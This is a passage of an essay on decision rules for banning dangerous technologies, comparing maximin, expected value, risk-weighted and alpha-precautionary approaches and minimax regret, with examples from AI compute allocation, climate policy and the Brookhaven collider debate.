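Those who use maximin to defend a ban could also argue that a well-enforced ban is so unlikely to fail that the possibility can be ignored. The ban would then guarantee a minimum outcome again, but the same standard has to apply to the technology. Someone who ignores a 5% chance that the ban fails can't then apply maximin because of a 5% chance that the technology is dangerous.

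Stricter enforcement might provide the guarantee, but it could also do great harm. Suppose a lockdown is certain to hold but is worth only 20 because of the surveillance and lost freedom. Maximin selects the lockdown because it is the only option that can't end in catastrophe. By expected value, the lockdown is better than acceptance only if the chance of danger is above 80%, and it is always worse than the ordinary ban, which is worth at least 30 on average. Most people would care a lot about the difference between 20 and 100, so by Gardiner's conditions they shouldn't use maximin here.

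### Making estimates anyway

Douglas proposes a procedure for making decisions about research that could be used for good or harm. Using the best estimates available, people would list the possible outcomes of each option, combine them into complete descriptions of what might happen, give each description a value and a probability, and choose the option with the highest expected value. He then considers how far people should depart from this procedure if various objections to it are right.

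One objection is that the estimates may be little better than guesses. If expected value is an imperfect indicator, as Douglas suggests, people might reasonably choose a slightly lower-scoring option whose consequences they understand much better. In the table, acceptance leads by only 60 to 57 when the chance of danger is 40%, which is far too small a difference to decide between the options if the inputs are guesses.

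Douglas accepts that the estimates may be biased, but thinks writing the numbers down can make bias easier to notice. If people are known to underestimate the worst outcomes, a government could give those outcomes extra weight. Calculating expected value also takes time and expertise, so a committee might do the calculations and give scientists a simple rule to follow. Expected value would still be the standard for judging the rule.

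Another objection is that it matters who does the harm. Many people think killing is worse than failing to prevent a death. A government with this view might give more weight to deaths caused by its own enforcement than to deaths caused by people who break the ban. Douglas suggests including such weights in the calculation so everyone can see how much they change the result.

A cautious person may also want to give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) describes a way to do this without looking only at the worst case. Expected value multiplies each improvement by the probability *p* of getting at least that much. In one of Buchak's examples, a cautious person multiplies the improvement by *p*² instead.

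With a 40% chance of danger and an *e* of 50%, the ban has an 80% chance of being worth at least 60 and a 30% chance of being worth 90. Its cautious value is 0.64 × 60 + 0.09 × 30, or about 41. Acceptance has a 60% chance of being worth 100, so its cautious value is 36. The cautious rule therefore favors the ban, although acceptance has the higher expected value. The rule lowers the chance of danger needed to justify the ban from 45% to about 33%. If the ban is certain to hold, the drop is larger, from 40% to about 23%, so cautious people have an especially strong reason to want reliable enforcement.

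Buchak argues that when policymakers don't know how other people feel about risk, they should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. They would then choose costly protection against even a fairly small risk of climate disaster. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk aversion is a better basis for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown probabilities. If so, a government can justify caution without claiming complete ignorance.

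### Fat tails

Estimates are least reliable for rare and extreme disasters. In *Uncertainty*, Farber (2012) contrasts the bell curve, in which extreme events quickly become negligible, with "fat-tailed" distributions, in which they don't. If disasters ten times as large are only ten times as rare, each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount to the average loss. The average therefore depends on the largest disaster people consider.

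The largest disasters hardly ever appear in the data, so researchers can't measure how quickly probability falls as disasters get larger. Farber cites a result by Weitzman that people with limited data should therefore act as if the distribution had a fat tail, meaning that the probability falls slowly. This holds even if extreme events are really very unlikely, because they can't be confident of that.

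Farber proposes what he calls the α-precautionary principle. Officials choose a plausible best case and worst case for each option and decide how much weight, α, to give the worst. The value of an option is then

α × (worst case) + (1 − α) × (best case)

In the earlier example, where the chance of danger is between 10% and 60%, the two cases are the lowest and highest expected values. An α of 1 gives the lowest, and an α of 0.5 gives the midpoint. The ban is the better choice if α is above about 0.71. Farber likes this method because politicians and the public can understand the question of how pessimistic to be, which is often hard to see in technical models.

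He recommends strict action on climate change. If the worst case is a loss of $1,000 trillion and the best is a gain of $1 trillion, doing nothing carries a weighted loss of about $9 trillion even when α, the weight on the worst case, is only 0.01. He is less strict about nanotechnology, where the best case might include new cancer treatments and clean water for everyone. He would allow research to continue but restrict uses that expose the public until more is known about the risks.

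However, the climate example assumes that the precautions work. If officials apply the formula to a ban and use single outcomes as the best and worst cases, the worst case is 0 for both the ban and acceptance, while the best is 90 for the ban and 100 for acceptance. Acceptance then scores higher at any α below 1, no matter how likely the ban is to hold. Farber's method is more useful for bans if the best and worst cases are averages that include the chance of enforcement.

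### Gan's use of minimax regret

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) applied minimax regret to a related problem. Before anyone knows how well safety research works, a regulator must commit to fixed shares of an AI company's computing power for developing stronger AI, doing safety research and serving customers.

Gan considers 13 possibilities. For example, safety research might be only a quarter as productive as expected, its findings might apply poorly to stronger systems, or the work might accidentally speed up AI development. For each possibility, Gan finds the best division the regulator could have chosen with full knowledge, subject to limits on delay and on how much service customers lose. The chosen rule has the smallest worst-case shortfall compared with these divisions.

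In one main version, the rule gives 50% of computing power to developing stronger AI, 14.5% to safety research and the rest to customers. The chance of catastrophe under this split is at most 5.9 percentage points higher than under the best informed choice. In the ten possibilities where safety work doesn't speed up AI development, the difference is almost zero.

The rule still leaves a 58% chance of catastrophe under Gan's baseline assumptions, and a more than 99% chance if AI remains dangerous after development ends. Regret is low in the second case only because no available choice would do much better. A ban could likewise have low regret if catastrophe is nearly certain whether the technology is banned or accepted.

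Gan notes that the ranking of rules may also depend on how one measures risk. In the most dangerous case, the rule cuts the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point, from 99.98% to 99.25%. But this raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.02% to 0.75%, which someone who cared about proportional changes would consider a large improvement.

Minimax regret can also show which facts are most worth learning. Learning whether safety work speeds up AI would eliminate the 5.9-point regret, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would leave it unchanged. In the payoff table, learning whether the technology is dangerous would eliminate all regret, but learning only whether the ban would hold would leave a regret of up to 40. This is a reason to fund testing of the technology, though monitoring can also make the ban more likely to hold.

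A serious weakness of minimax regret is that an option nobody should choose can change the decision. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that is worth 130 if the technology is safe and −100 if it is dangerous. The ban's maximum regret is now 70, because the ban would miss out on the 130 if the technology is safe. Acceptance still has a maximum regret of 60, so it becomes the recommended choice. If the proposal is withdrawn, the ban wins again. This violates a central requirement of choice theory, which *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) describes as the rule that an acceptable option should stay acceptable when other options disappear. A government that uses minimax regret therefore has to be careful about which proposals it considers.

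In the companion paper on risk ceilings, Gan uses a stricter standard. A promise counts as a guarantee only if it holds for every level of safety-research productivity that the regulator can't rule out. Whether it counts therefore depends only on the most pessimistic possibility, as with maximin.

### A tiny chance of ruin

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examines a dispute about a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that the collider might create a particle that would start a reaction and consume the Earth. One group of physicists used astronomical observations to argue that the chance of this was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and called the experiment safe.

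With six billion people alive, a risk of that size would mean 120 deaths on average. Another group's most conservative limit would have allowed 60,000 deaths on average. These figures were upper limits, and separate theoretical arguments suggested the real risk was much lower. But Kent thinks the limits alone shouldn't have reassured anyone. He calculates that the risk would have to be below about one in a million billion per year to be consistent with official radiation policy, even if future generations didn't count.

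The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the original calculations, suggested Compton had made up the figure. Kent wants governments to agree on how much risk is acceptable before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and to include experts with no stake in it. Otherwise, scientists may calculate the risk first and then decide it is low enough.

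Expected value weights each outcome by its probability, so it can already justify a lot of caution about small risks. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use published estimates to calculate that Americans face about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster over the next decade. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a tenth of that risk would be worth about $10,000 per person. Shulman and Thornley therefore argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes, even counting only the benefits to people alive today.

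If extinction counts as far worse than the deaths it causes, a ban becomes worth adopting at a much lower chance of danger. For example, if a catastrophe in the payoff table is worth −1,000,000 instead of 0, a ban with a 50% chance of holding is worth adopting once the chance of danger exceeds one in 20,000. Shulman and Thornley worry that giving future generations overwhelming weight would lead governments to impose extreme costs for tiny reductions in risk, which voters wouldn't accept.

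An alternative is to minimize the chance of catastrophe before considering anything else. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued that rules like this conflict with other reasonable principles of choice. Critics replied that precaution is meant for cases where people can't compare all the probabilities or values, but Stewart proves that the conflict remains in those cases too.

Suppose two bans are equally likely to end in catastrophe, but the second is more likely to preserve useful medical research. The simplest precautionary rule treats them as equally acceptable, although the second is clearly better. Supporters could fix this by using other benefits to break ties, but Stewart also proves a conflict for a version of the rule that doesn't require such ties. A rule that always puts the chance of catastrophe first would still give up almost any benefit to reduce that chance by one in a billion.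 Kent proposes agreeing on a risk limit in advance, which would avoid this problem but treat risks just above and just below the limit very differently.

### When both choices could be ruinous

Treating catastrophe as infinitely bad doesn't help if the ban might also lead to one. Suppose acceptance has a chance *a* of causing a catastrophe, and a failed ban is *k* times as dangerous. If a ban that holds is completely safe and only catastrophes matter, the ban is better when

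*e* > 1 − 1/*k*

This condition does not depend on the chance *a*. If a failed ban is twice as dangerous as acceptance, the ban needs at least a 50% chance of holding, whether the technology is very dangerous or only slightly so. People who disagree about how dangerous the technology is could therefore still agree about the ban, as long as they agree on *e* and *k*.

The size of the danger matters again if a ban that holds could also be ruinous, for example because enforcement starts a war or the technology would have prevented a pandemic. Suppose that risk is 2%, *e* is 70%, and a failed ban is again twice as dangerous as acceptance. Solving the earlier break-even calculation for *a* shows that the ban reduces the total risk only if *a* is above 3.5%.

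Rough ranges may be enough to decide. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is between 2% and 20% if the technology is accepted, and between 3% and 8% if it is banned. Even someone who gives the worst case a weight of only 0.1, and the best case 0.9, should then choose the ban, because its worst case is much better than that of acceptance and its best case is only slightly worse.

If people know nothing about the probabilities, and each choice could cause a catastrophe that the other would have prevented and the two catastrophes are equally bad, maximin and minimax regret both produce a tie. Sunstein admits that no simple rule can settle the hardest cases. He would generally accept too many precautions for peace of mind, but that preference offers little help if a precaution could itself destroy civilization. A government in this position might do better to change the options. If safety research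 or an agreed plan for ending the ban made a failed ban only 25% more dangerous than acceptance, instead of twice as dangerous, the *e* required by the formula would fall from 50% to 20%.
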